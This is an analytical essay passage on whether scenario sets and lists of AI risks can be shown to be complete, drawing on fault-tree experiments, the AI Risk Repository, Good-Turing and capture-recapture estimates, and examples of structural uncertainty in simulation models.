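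Omitting a variable can change which of two scenario sets has the higher coverage score. Suppose set A has four scenarios in four of the nine cells, and set B has six scenarios, two in each of three cells. Set A scores 4/9 and set B scores 3/9. Adding an omitted variable with two values doubles the number of cells to 18. If the scenarios in set A all have the same value on that variable, while each pair in set B has one of each, set A now scores 4/18 and set B scores 6/18.

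In the 1962 discussion, Dennis Lindley argued instead that all probabilities are conditional, and that a result simply means "given that there is nothing new". If somebody proposed a brilliant hypothesis the next day, he would include it. Barnard replied that probabilities are then comparable only if they rest on the same assumptions. The scores for the UK government's two sets of AI scenarios have this problem, because they rest on different definitions of the axes. E. S. Pearson suggested drily that people start out knowing that their probabilities are conditional and "when you come to the answer you forget about it". Readers can easily do the same with a coverage score, since the percentage is easier to remember than the list of variables behind it.

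### Can any check show that a list is complete?

A sceptic can turn these difficulties into a general argument:

1. A check compares a scenario set with a finite list of possibilities that somebody has stated.
2. However long the list is, there could be a relevant possibility that is not on it.
3. The set would pass the check whether or not that possibility exists.
4. So passing the check doesn't prove that the set is complete.

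The argument depends on the second premise. That premise can be false for software testers, who have a fixed list of inputs, but there is no such list of possible AI futures.

The argument therefore holds for AI scenarios, but it is only about proof. A check can still reveal that a list is incomplete, as Wenmackers and Romeijn show with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. This result is 3.2 million times as likely if the kitchen is careless, but even a careless kitchen would produce it only about once in 3,000 visits. Because neither explanation fits well, she thinks of a third, that her test strips are contaminated. Scenario analysts rarely get such a sign that their list is incomplete in time to use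 it.

The philosopher Kyle Stanford gives the sceptic historical support. *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023) summarises his argument that scientists who chose the most promising theory of their day repeatedly failed to think of valid alternatives that later scientists accepted. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, hadn't considered special relativity. Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing alternatives too. In a passage quoted in *Thinning the Jungle of “Unconceived Alternatives”* (2025), he adds that scientists may need some of these alternatives even to understand the theories that come later. Those theories would then be among the possibilities for which people lack the concepts.

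Stanford's argument applies only partly to scenarios. It concerns rival explanations of evidence that scientists already have, while a planner can often foresee an event without the right theory of its cause. But the planner also has to foresee inventions, which may depend on theories that don't exist yet.

Shimony argues in *Vindication* that if we let the suspicion of unspecified errors undermine every check, we block inquiry and gain nothing. He would rather give every seriously proposed hypothesis a real chance and rely on people's ability to make intelligent guesses. This is a good reason to use the scenarios one has, but not to call them complete. The argument also works better in science, where a later experiment can correct a mistake, than in planning for a crisis that happens once.

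Another reply is that past surprises are evidence about future ones. Steele and Stefánsson think people can learn to recognise the situations in which they tend to overlook things, such as new or very complex ones. They give radical technological change as a prime example. Karni and Vierø (2016) likewise model people with beliefs about how likely they are to discover consequences they can't yet imagine. I find no fault with this reply within its limits.

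But a record of surprises supports the sceptic's conclusion, because it is evidence that the current list is incomplete too. A planner can use the record to estimate roughly how often to expect a surprise, and perhaps how bad surprises tend to be, but not to work out which scenario to add.

Something that decision-makers are unaware of is often already known to somebody else. Scientists discovered the greenhouse effect in the nineteenth century, but it didn't become widely known until the 1970s. When Iceland built its first hydropower plant in 1904, some people saw imported coal as the alternative, and the effect on the climate played no part in the decision. Steele and Stefánsson think the choice was arguably right, even though the people who made it were unaware of one of the best reasons for it.

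Consulting more widely, for instance in workshops, can therefore turn many unknown unknowns into listed questions. This is harder than it looks in hindsight. An adviser who searched the scientific literature for threats in 1904 would have found the greenhouse effect among many ideas that came to nothing, with little to indicate which one belonged in the plan. Consultation would not have helped the early industrialists at all, because nobody had discovered the effect yet.

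## How much experts leave out, and whether the rest can be estimated

Asking more people helps only if they know of possibilities the analyst has missed. The easiest way to measure how much people leave out is to compare their list with a longer one. Psychologists have done this for car faults and personal decisions, and other researchers have made a similar comparison for lists of AI risks. Some statistical methods are designed to estimate how much is missing from every list.

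### A car that won't start

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012; reprint of a 1978 paper) tested how leaving out branches affects people's estimates. The full tree for a car that won't start had seven branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Some people saw this tree, and others saw one without the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. Both groups imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch they saw.

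Non-experts who saw the full tree put 8 of the 100 cases under "all other problems" and 39 under the three branches missing from the shorter tree. Those who saw the shorter tree should therefore have put about 47 cases under "all other problems", but they put only 14 there and assigned the rest to the branches they were shown. Experienced mechanics did better, but they still put only 22 cases there when the full tree implied 44.

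*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later study of the same effect, also compared people with more and less knowledge of the subject. It found that the more knowledgeable people were more accurate and less biased, but they too failed to adjust fully.

The benchmark of 47 in the car experiment is another group's estimate, not what garages found, so the experiment can't confirm that 47 is right. It does show that people's estimates for "everything else" depend heavily on which possibilities somebody has named, and that they don't rise nearly enough when large possibilities are left out.

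This matters for anyone who relies on a catch-all to make up for an incomplete list. The policymaker considering whether to cool the planet with reflective particles gave unlisted outcomes a probability of 10%, which made the plan look slightly worse than doing nothing. A policymaker who underestimated that probability as badly as the non-experts did would have put it at about 3%. The expected difference would then have been $0.97 \times 10 - 0.03 \times 100 = 6.7$ instead of $-1$, and the plan would have looked clearly better than doing nothing.

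### Why "everything else" gets too little

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability: people underestimate the missing causes because those causes don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity: some causes fit more than one branch. Someone who thinks of a car that only clicks when the key turns might blame the starting system on the full tree and the battery on the shorter one. The third is credibility: people trust whoever drew the tree to have included the important branches. To tell these explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the tree was, and separately recorded which causes people could think of.

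The explanations have different consequences for scenario planning. If availability causes the effect, analysts should prompt people to think of more possibilities before asking for a probability. If ambiguity causes it, analysts need clearer definitions, and part of the effect isn't a mistake, because people are putting some cases in another branch that also fits. Credibility would be a particular problem for official scenarios. A reader who knows that more than 70 experts helped a government write a set could reasonably infer that anything left out is unlikely, even if the government left it out for another reason.

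The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a more general account in 1994, called support theory. It holds that people judge the probability of a description of an event, and that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support $s$, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability that $A$ rather than $B$ is true is

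$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}.$$

If $A$ covers two separate possibilities, $A_1$ and $A_2$, then naming them can increase the support but not reduce it:

$$s(A) \leq s(A_1) + s(A_2).$$

Naming a possibility reminds people of it and makes it more vivid, so the theory includes the availability explanation.

The car experiment gives a rough idea of how strong this effect can be. With the full tree, non-experts gave 53 cases to the three named branches that the shorter tree kept. If those branches have 53 units of support in both versions, and "all other problems" gets 14% of cases in the shorter tree, then the support $s$ for that branch satisfies $s/(s + 53) = 0.14$, so $s$ is about 9. The same causes had 47 units of support when most of them had names, so removing the names cut their support by about four-fifths.

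Fischhoff and colleagues also found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two branches. Support theory predicts this too. A scenario set could have the same effect. If an analyst describes three versions of a future with fast AI progress and only one with slow progress, readers may come to think fast progress is more likely, even if the analyst wrote three versions only to test different policies.

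### Starting from a blank page

People in the fault-tree experiments responded to a list somebody else had written, but analysts usually have to write their own. *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, a technical report from the 1980s, reviews earlier experiments in which students had to think of possible actions in a realistic problem. The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues ran many of these experiments. Students rarely came up with all the actions worth considering, and several studies replicated this result. In one experiment, offering substantial sums of money raised neither the number nor the quality of the students' ideas, so lack of effort seems an unlikely explanation.

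The students may not have known enough about the problems. That explanation is weaker when people list what they themselves want from a decision, as they did in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008). In two of the studies, business students listed everything that mattered to them in choosing a business school. In the third, students looking for a summer internship listed what they wanted from one. The researchers then gave the students a longer list and asked them to tick every objective relevant to them and mark those they had already written down in some form.

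| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executives | Internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable participants | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives on the researchers' list | 28 | 31 | 29 |
| Average number ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Of these, already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only from the researchers' list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Share missed | 56% | 54% | 53% |

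The students choosing internships had a week to think, with a reminder halfway through, but they missed about as much as the others. People also missed objectives that mattered to them. Among the executives, 79% had missed at least one of the five objectives they later ranked highest, and 35% had missed the most important one. The internship students rated the importance of each objective from 1 to 9, and those they had missed averaged 6.8, compared with 7.4 for those they had thought of.

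People may have ticked extra items to look thorough, so Bond and colleagues tested for careless answers by adding an invented objective, mentoring other employees, to the lists that the internship students rated. Its average rating was only 2.9. The researchers think participants were too lenient when they matched their own lists to the longer one, which made their own lists look more complete than they were. For instance, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" with "helps me make good networking contacts", and the researchers counted it as a match.

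Bond and colleagues' own list had gaps too. They had drawn it up from discussions among themselves and conversations with former students, but people in the first study wrote down an average of 1.8 objectives that had no match on it. For the second study, the researchers added three of the popular ones, including the school's ranking, which many applicants obviously care about.

Experienced managers did no better in a real case. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of Seagate Software, a new company that the disk-drive maker Seagate was assembling from about a dozen firms it had bought. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders, employees and society. Each executive could then correct and add to a written list of what they had said. The combined lists contained 39 objectives, which the group agreed represented what the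 company wanted to achieve. The average executive had mentioned 14 of them (36%), and the most thorough had mentioned 23.

Some of this gap probably reflects different jobs, since a head of sales has less reason to think about product standards. That is a reason to ask people in different jobs. It also helps to prompt them. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, found that people listed more objectives if they saw category names, or if the researchers challenged them to do better and warned them that important items were missing. The additional objectives were no worse than the others.

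Scenario analysts face this problem because objectives determine which outcomes a set of scenarios should describe. A government that forgets it cares about loneliness will have no reason to include it as a variable. Missing events are harder to identify than missing objectives. People can recognise their own goals on a list, but somebody has to think of a danger before it can be listed, and even then people may not recognise that it is real.

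### What lists of AI risks leave out

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collects published frameworks that classify the risks of AI. Its latest version covers 74 documents with 1,725 entries. The researchers sorted 1,506 of the entries into 24 categories, such as fraud, environmental harm, and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. The average framework mentioned eight of the 24 categories, with a range of one to 20.

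Slattery and colleagues started from a well-known 2022 taxonomy by Laura Weidinger and colleagues and added categories for whatever it couldn't accommodate. The original covers 13 of the 24 final categories. It had no place for competition between AI developers, failures of governance, attacks on AI systems, or AI that pursues its own goals. An analyst who used its categories as variables could have written a set of scenarios that scored 100% on that list and 54% on the later one. Weidinger and colleagues wrote only about language models, so these omissions aren't a fault in their work, but an analyst who applied their list to all of AI would have left out the same categories.

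Even the most complete framework left out four categories: the welfare of AI systems, the devaluation of human work, the loss of a shared sense of reality, and AI that works less well for some groups of people than for others. AI welfare appears in only two of the 74 documents.

The average of eight categories exaggerates how much the writers overlooked. Many frameworks have a narrow purpose, and one of the two that mention only one category is a report entirely about risks from interacting AI systems. A missing category also doesn't prove that the writers were unaware of it. The repository records 12 categories, none about malicious use, for a 2023 document by the Government Office for Science. Yet in the same year the Office was writing its 'Wild West' scenario, in which criminals use many of the AI tools on the market. One researcher usually decided each entry's category, and nobody outside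 the team has tested whether others would sort them the same way.

The list has also grown. According to MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), the first version, from August 2024, had about 770 entries from 43 frameworks. Three updates added another 31 frameworks and more than doubled the number of entries, but the number of categories rose only from 23 to 24. The new category is multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact. In one example, driving models that had learned American and Indian customs for giving way to emergency vehicles blocked the road in 77.5% of scenarios, although they all had the goal of clearing it.

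Broad categories can absorb almost anything, so the fact that so many new entries needed only one more category doesn't show that the categories are nearly complete. One of the frameworks added in 2025 covers robots and other AI systems with physical bodies. The researchers placed its risks in nine existing categories, including privacy, inequality and weapons. A planner would still need different measures for a robot that injures someone than for a chatbot that gives bad advice.

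Combining lists is better than relying on one, but the result contains only what somebody in the collection wrote down. Slattery and colleagues left out documents that weren't in English or that covered only a single type of risk, industry or place. They also left 219 entries uncategorised because they were too vague or didn't describe a risk. They suggest that companies use the 24 categories as a checklist to ensure "comprehensive risk consideration". The checklist can ensure that a company considers what these 74 documents mention, but the researchers' own finding about multi-agent risks is a reason not to promise more.

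### Estimating what is missing from repeated answers

An analyst can estimate how many answers are missing without knowing what they are. If people keep giving the same answers, there are probably few left to collect, and if almost every answer is new, there are probably many.

Alan Turing and I. J. Good turned this idea into a formula while breaking codes in the Second World War, and Good published it in 1953. Let $n$ be the number of mentions collected and $f_1$ the number of items that came up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next mention is new is

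$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose an analyst asks 12 specialists for five ways each that AI could disrupt the electricity supply. Nine of their 60 answers come up only once, so an estimated 9/60, or about 15%, of further answers from similar specialists would be new.

The formula assumes that the next answer will be like one picked at random from the 60 already given. An answer picked this way is new compared with the other 59 only if nobody else gave it, which is true of nine of the 60.

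The estimate requires answers that come independently from the same source, and a fixed rule for deciding when two answers are the same. Answers from specialists who discussed the question beforehand aren't independent. The matching rule also affects the result. If the analyst merges "hackers attack a power station" and "hackers attack the grid", two items that each came up once become one that came up twice, and the estimate falls from 15% to 12%.

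The estimate gives the chance that the next answer will be new, but not the number of items still missing. A 15% chance could mean 15 missing items, each with a 1% chance of coming up in any one answer, or 150 items with a 0.1% chance each. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful the missing items would be, because people may seldom mention a danger that would be disastrous.

The method works well on the Seagate interviews. The 12 executives mentioned the 39 objectives 170 times, counting each objective once per person. Only three objectives came from just one executive each: helping customers concentrate on their core business, recognising employees' achievements, and being a good corporate citizen. The Good-Turing estimate is 3/170, or 1.8%, so a thirteenth executive would probably have added little. A related formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the smallest number of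 items likely to be missing. It divides the square of the number of items mentioned once by double the number mentioned twice. Seven objectives came from two executives each, so the result is $3^2/(2 \times 7)$, or 0.6 of an objective.

Each executive left out almost two-thirds of the combined list, yet together they seem to have named nearly everything people like them would say. This is good evidence that interviewing the whole group was worthwhile and that Keeney could reasonably stop there, but we can't infer from it what customers or former employees would have added.

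### Estimating it from the overlap between two lists

Ecologists use capture-recapture to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching all of them. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. The share of marked fish in the second batch indicates what share of the lake's fish they caught the first time. The method works the same way for two lists.

Suppose two teams independently list ways in which AI could disrupt the electricity supply. The first finds 20, the second finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the possibilities, its 15 items are 60% of 25. In general, for lists of $n_1$ and $n_2$ items with $m$ in common,

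$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{12} = 25.$$

The teams have found $20 + 15 - 12 = 23$ different items between them, so the method estimates that two are missing.

This estimate also depends on recognising when two items are the same. If the teams had described two of the shared possibilities so differently that the analyst missed the matches, the overlap would fall to 10 and the estimate would rise to 30. Slattery and colleagues found this difficulty with AI risks. Some frameworks use "privacy" to mean a model leaking personal data from its training, while others use it to mean government surveillance. Matching by the word alone would make the overlap too large and the estimate too small.

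### Possibilities that neither team could find

Now suppose that there are 25 more ways for AI to disrupt the electricity supply, and that neither team could have thought of any of them, perhaps because they depend on a kind of AI that nobody has built. The true total is now 50, but the first team still lists 20 items, the second lists 15, and 12 match. The estimate is therefore still 25, and it would be 25 however many of these unimagined ways there were.

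A bigger sample wouldn't help. If both teams worked for another year and found every possibility they could, each would have the same 25 items. The estimate would be $25 \times 25/25 = 25$, and the analyst would confidently conclude that nothing was missing. Good-Turing has the same weakness, because possibilities that nobody in the group would ever mention don't affect how often the others come up. Both methods can estimate only the missing items that the same people could still have produced.

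Usually a possibility is harder to think of rather than impossible, and then the error depends on whether the teams find the same ones hard. Write $p_i$ and $q_i$ for the chances that the first and second team find possibility $i$, and $\bar p$ and $\bar q$ for the averages over all $N$ possibilities. If both teams work separately, then on average the estimate comes out near

$$\hat N \approx N \, \frac{\bar p\,\bar q}{\bar p\,\bar q + \mathrm{cov}(p, q)},$$

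where the covariance is positive if possibilities that are easy for one team also tend to be easy for the other. The estimate is then too low. The next table applies this to 50 possibilities, half of them technical and half political, with teams that each find 25 on average.

| What the teams are good at | Team 1 finds: technical, political | Team 2 finds: technical, political | Expected overlap | Estimate (true total 50) |
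|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything equally | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 12.5 | 50 |
| Both mainly technical | 80%, 20% | 80%, 20% | 17 | 37 |
| Both only technical | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 25 | 25 |
| Opposite subjects | 80%, 20% | 20%, 80% | 8 | 78 |

Two teams of engineers would therefore get an estimate that is too low, while a team of engineers and a team of political scientists could get one that is too high. The mixed pair would still be the better choice, because in the table such pairs together find 42 different possibilities on average, compared with 33 for two mainly technical teams.

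With three or more lists, statisticians can correct for some of this by estimating how strongly the lists in each pair depend on each other and adjusting the total. But they still have to assume something about the items missing from every list, since there are no data on those. They often assume that the lists have no tendency to miss the same items beyond what the dependence between pairs explains. If everyone who wrote a list lacked the same concept, that assumption would be false, and no one could tell from the lists.

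### The estimates tried on AI risks

The AI Risk Repository can show how these methods would have performed. By the end of 2024, it included 56 frameworks. They mention the current categories 439 times, counting each category at most once per framework, and only AI welfare is mentioned exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate is 1/439, or 0.2%, so an analyst would have expected almost nothing new.

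The next 18 frameworks contain 168 mentions. Five of those mentions (3%, about 13 times the estimated rate) are of multi-agent risks, a category the repository doesn't record for any of the first 56 frameworks.

The estimate could have failed for several reasons. AI agents were becoming more common by 2025, so the new frameworks didn't come from quite the same source as the old ones. The researchers had also designed their categories to fit the documents they already had, which would leave few categories with a single mention. And they may not have rechecked the earlier frameworks for multi-agent risks after adding that category. In that case, some early writers may have mentioned such risks and the researchers put them under another heading, so the estimate would have failed because of how the documents were coded rather than because nobody had thought of the risk.

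Capture-recapture estimates vary widely with the choice of lists. Weidinger and colleagues published one taxonomy in 2021 and another in 2022, and the repository records the same 13 categories for both. The estimate from this pair is $13 \times 13/13 = 13$, which would mean that nothing is missing, although the combined list has 24 categories. A 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues covers six categories and shares three with the 2022 taxonomy, so that pair gives $13 \times 6/3 = 26$, which is close to 24 only by luck. A 2023 survey of AI alignment by Jiaming Ji and colleagues covers three categories and shares none with the 2022 taxonomy, so the formula divides by zero.

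The first pair is an extreme case, because the same group wrote both taxonomies, but many of the other frameworks aren't independent either. Of the first 43, Slattery and colleagues found 13 by following citations to and from documents already included. People who read each other's lists tend to include the same risks and miss the same ones, which pushes the estimates down. A high estimate from such lists is therefore a good reason to keep looking, but a low one mainly means that these writers have little more to add and that the analyst should ask somebody else.

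## What varying a model's parameters leaves fixed

A computer can produce far more scenarios than any group of experts can write down. An analyst builds a simulation model and runs it thousands of times with different inputs, and each run produces a different future. The large number of futures can make the set look complete even when important ones are missing.

A model's parameters are the numbers an analyst can change from run to run, such as a growth rate. Its structure is everything that stays the same, including its variables, equations and causal links. Parameter uncertainty is doubt about which numbers are right, and structural uncertainty is doubt about which equations are right. Running the same model with more parameter values reduces the chance of missing an outcome because of the numbers chosen, but not the chance of missing one because of the model's structure.

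### How one model produces thousands of scenarios

Steven Bankes coined the term exploratory modelling for this practice. The analyst chooses the uncertain inputs, gives each one a range, and runs the model on many combinations of values from those ranges. *Sensitivity Analysis*, a chapter of an online guide to the subject, gives two reasons to prefer this to a handful of written scenarios. A small set misses many futures, and each written scenario, like the UK government's Take-Off, changes several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused any failure. If energy demand rises by 5% in one scenario and 30% in another, and only the second ends badly, readers can't tell where in between the trouble starts, whereas a thousand runs across the range can show them.

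Testing every combination of ten inputs with ten values each would take ten billion runs, so analysts test a sample. A common design, the Latin hypercube, divides each input's range into as many slices as there are runs, such as 1,000 slices for 1,000 runs, and samples each slice once.

The analyst then has to reduce the runs to a few scenarios that people can read. *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering* (Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser, 2024) does this for a fictional protest movement. The researchers group runs that follow similar courses over time and look for the range of inputs behind each group. The paper presents its model as a demonstration, not a validated account of protest. At its core, people go from potential to active to retired protesters. A movement that turned into a political party would fit none of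 these categories, so no number of runs could produce it, just as Polyscene could not produce a railway that its model of Panama lacked.

### One missing term

A toy model of AI progress shows how much can depend on a single term. Suppose that capability is measured by an index $C$ and that human researchers add $g$ points to it every year:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + g.$$

An analyst runs this model with 10,000 evenly spaced values of $g$ between 5 and 25. The runs cover the range almost perfectly, and every one is a straight line. Progress is faster in some runs than in others, but it never accelerates, because the yearly gain within each run is constant.

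Now suppose that AI also helps with research, and helps more as it improves:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t + g + f\,(C_t - C_0).$$

Each year's gain is now $1 + f$ times the gain of the year before.

| Total gain after | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g = 10$, no feedback | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| $g = 10$, $f = 0.5$ | 10 | 25 | 47.5 | 81.3 | 131.9 |

After five years, the 10,000 runs without feedback have gained between 25 and 125 points. The run with feedback has gained more than any of them, although its value of $g$ is in the lower half of the range.

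The original model is the new one with $f$ set to zero. Once the analyst has added the term, $f$ is a parameter, so the line between parameters and structure depends on how the analyst writes the equations. An analyst can turn any structural alternative into a parameter after thinking of it.

Past data may not reveal the missing term. If AI doesn't help with research until the index passes some threshold, both models produce identical histories up to that point, so a perfect fit to data from that period supports them equally.

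Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration either. If each point gained also makes the next one harder to gain, the yearly gain might grow by a factor of $1 + f - d$, where $d$ measures the added difficulty. Progress then speeds up only if $f$ is larger than $d$. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: better AI does more research work, more research work adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The middle link could fail if labs run short of the computing power they need for experiments. Davidson thinks this is still plausible, though recent progress counts against the view that the shortage would already have taken effect.

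Real forecasts are sensitive to this term too. Bio Anchors, a 2020 model by Ajeya Cotra, used the computing power needed to train artificial general intelligence to estimate when it might arrive. In 2023 Tom Davidson published a version with a term for AI improving itself. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that the median date moved from 2053 to 2043.

The textbook problem about lake pollution that Eker and Kwakkel used has the same feature. A lake loses a share $b$ of its phosphorus in each period, and its sediments return some of it. Without that return flow, the lake cleans itself once the pollution stops, whatever the value of $b$ between 0 and 1. With it, if $X$ is the amount of phosphorus and no more flows in, the lake gets worse whenever

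$$\frac{X^q}{1 + X^q} > bX.$$

For $q = 2$ and $b = 0.4$, the lake has a tipping point at $X = 0.5$. Above it, phosphorus climbs to 2 even though the town has stopped polluting. The tipping point disappears when $b$ is above 0.5, so the parameters matter. But an analyst who left the sediments out of the model would not find a tipping point at any value of $b$.

### What a "comprehensive" set contains

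In *Scenario search*, Steinmann and colleagues test their search for comprehensive sets on the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Members of two groups live on a grid, and anyone with too few neighbours from their own group moves to an empty square. The researchers vary how full the grid is and how many similar neighbours people want, from three to all eight. They record the share of people who are satisfied and the number of separate single-group neighbourhoods.

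They then plot every outcome as a point, with satisfaction on one axis and the number of neighbourhoods on the other. The model can reach slightly less than half of this space. A set of four scenarios forms the corners of a four-sided shape, and the closer the shape's area is to the area the model can reach, the more comprehensive the set is.

| Method | How it picks four scenarios | Area spanned, as a share of what the model can reach |
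|---|---|---|
| Scenario search | Finds the most extreme outcomes, then the four furthest apart | 105% |
| Archetypes | Guesses a high and a low value for each outcome | Almost 80% |
| Clustering | Sorts runs into four groups and takes the middle of each | About 40% |
| Scenario matrix | Combines the highest and lowest inputs | Under 20% |

The score of 105% is possible because the straight sides of the shape take in some outcomes that the model can't reach.

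The result for the matrix matters most for ordinary scenario planning, because the matrix imitates the common two-axis grid. Its inputs are as spread out as those of a set of four can be, but two of its futures are almost identical, and none has more than 40 neighbourhoods, although the model can produce about 150. A set can therefore score high on the diversity of its causes and low on the diversity of its results. People are poor at working out such results in their heads, which is a good argument for using simulation models.

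But "comprehensive" here describes how well four scenarios represent one model. In every run, people move only because of who their neighbours are. The model has no house prices, landlords or laws, so no run produces a city divided because banks refused loans to one group. Leaving that city out of the scenarios therefore does not lower the coverage score.

What counts as plausible also depends on the model. One future from the archetype method had many neighbourhoods and high satisfaction. Schelling's rules can't produce that combination, so it scored as implausible. For a real city, the same result might only mean that the model leaves out whatever would make that future possible. Steinmann and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes somebody has already shown the model to be suitable for the decision, and they warn that a simulation can give a false sense of security.

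### Whether even sampling is neutral

Analysts often sample every input evenly because they face deep uncertainty, in which people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities or the values at stake. Giving every combination of inputs the same weight seems to avoid taking sides. *Exploring How Our Models and Modelling Shape Scenario Discovery* (2020) calls this practice a cornerstone of work on deep uncertainty, then introduces a study that casts doubt on it.

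In that study, Quinn and colleagues (2020), in *Can exploratory modeling of water scarcity vulnerabilities and robustness be scenario neutral?*, look at hundreds of people and organisations with rights to water in the Colorado River Basin. They compare four ways to choose the future conditions of the river:

- even samples around recent history
- scenarios based on climate projections
- scenarios based on reconstructions of the distant past
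- even samples wide enough to span the other three

The four designs gave different results for which conditions threatened users most and which users were most secure. A water manager deciding what to monitor could therefore reach a different conclusion with each design, including the two meant to be neutral.

Sampling evenly across each input's range assumes that all values in the range are equally likely and that the inputs vary independently. To see why the second assumption matters, suppose a farm runs short of water only when a year is in both the hottest tenth and the driest tenth of the range. If heat and drought are independent, this happens in 1% of runs. If they always occur together, it happens in 10%, and an analyst who ranks dangers by their share of runs but assumes independence would understate this one tenfold.

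These problems arise before anybody questions the equations. An analyst who fixed them all would still be exploring a single structure.

### Ranges from climate models

Climate scientists have argued about this for two decades. In 2005 David Stainforth and colleagues reported on thousands of runs of one climate model, done on computers volunteered by the public. They varied parameters for processes such as cloud formation, and the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide ranged from less than 2 °C to more than 11 °C.

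In *Issues in the Interpretation of Climate Model Ensembles to Inform Decisions* (2007), Stainforth and other colleagues argued that such a range is a lower bound on the full range of uncertainty. Each run that scientists can't rule out is a possibility planners should consider. More runs, or a model with different equations, could add possibilities but not remove any.

The argument depends on the runs that scientists can't rule out, and evidence can reduce their number. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change put the very likely range at 2 to 5 °C, the top of which is well below the highest runs. So a range of raw model results can be too wide. It can also be too wide for one outcome and too narrow for another, for example if a model exaggerates warming but can't simulate an ice sheet collapsing.

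A more ambitious claim concerns small errors. In the butterfly effect, a tiny mistake about today's weather grows until it ruins the forecast. Erica Thompson gave the name "hawkmoth effect" to the idea that a tiny mistake in the equations can do the same. Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith illustrate it in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014) with fish in a pond. A forecaster believes that the population, as a share of its maximum, follows

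$$x_{t+1} = 4x_t(1 - x_t),$$

while it really follows

$$x_{t+1} = 0.9 \times 4x_t(1 - x_t) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{16}{5}\,x_t(1 - 2x_t^2 + x_t^3).$$

From the same starting point, the two never differ by more than about 0.005 after one step. Starting both at exactly 0.3 gives:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster's equation | 0.840 | 0.538 | 0.088 | 0.448 | 0.043 |
| True equation | 0.837 | 0.540 | 0.097 | 0.345 | 0.347 |

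By the tenth step, the forecast is useless. Allowing for uncertainty about the starting point doesn't fix this, because the forecaster still applies the wrong equation to every starting value. In the paper's story, someone who sets betting odds by the model's probabilities goes bankrupt.

Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (2016) that the example doesn't undermine climate projections. Those projections are mostly of averages over decades, which a model can get right even if it gets individual years wrong. In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2019), Lukas Nabergall, Alejandro Navas and Winsberg added that nobody had shown such sensitivity to be common, and that the mathematical results cited for it prove something else. The pond example gives the critics some support, because both equations eventually send the population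 all over the range from 0 to 1, and a planner who needed only that range could use the wrong equation and still get the right answer.

The critics seem right that the pond example alone proves little about models in general. But scenario analysts still have reason to worry, because the feedback term in the AI example was large, and leaving it out ruined the forecast even without chaos.

In the "model-land" of Thompson and Smith's *Escape from Model-Land* (2019), the model is perfect, so an event in 5% of runs has a probability of 5%. The paper describes two ways to relate a model's results to the real world. If forecasters can check their predictions repeatedly, as weather forecasters do every day, they can learn how far to trust the model. Otherwise, experts have to judge how likely the model is to mislead.

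Suppose an expert gives a model an 80% chance of being adequate, and thinks an event that occurs in 5% of its runs would have a 50% chance if the model is inadequate. The probability is then

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.14.$$

Most of this comes from the case in which the model is wrong. Running the model cannot produce the 50%, which is a guess about "everything else" and has all the difficulties of such guesses.

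### The shape of the curve in *AI 2027*

Forecasts of advanced AI depend heavily on structural choices. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a timeline model alongside *AI 2027*, a story in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Their most likely year for artificial general intelligence was 2027, and their median dates were somewhat later.

One of its inputs was the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that an AI completes half the time. Forecasters have to decide how it will grow. If every doubling takes $T$ months, then $n$ doublings take $nT$ months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they take

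$$T\,\frac{1 - 0.9^n}{0.1},$$

which never exceeds $10T$, even for an infinite number of doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the two curves give these times:

| Doublings needed | Equal doubling times | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 20 | 90 months | 40 months |
| 48 | 216 months | 45 months |

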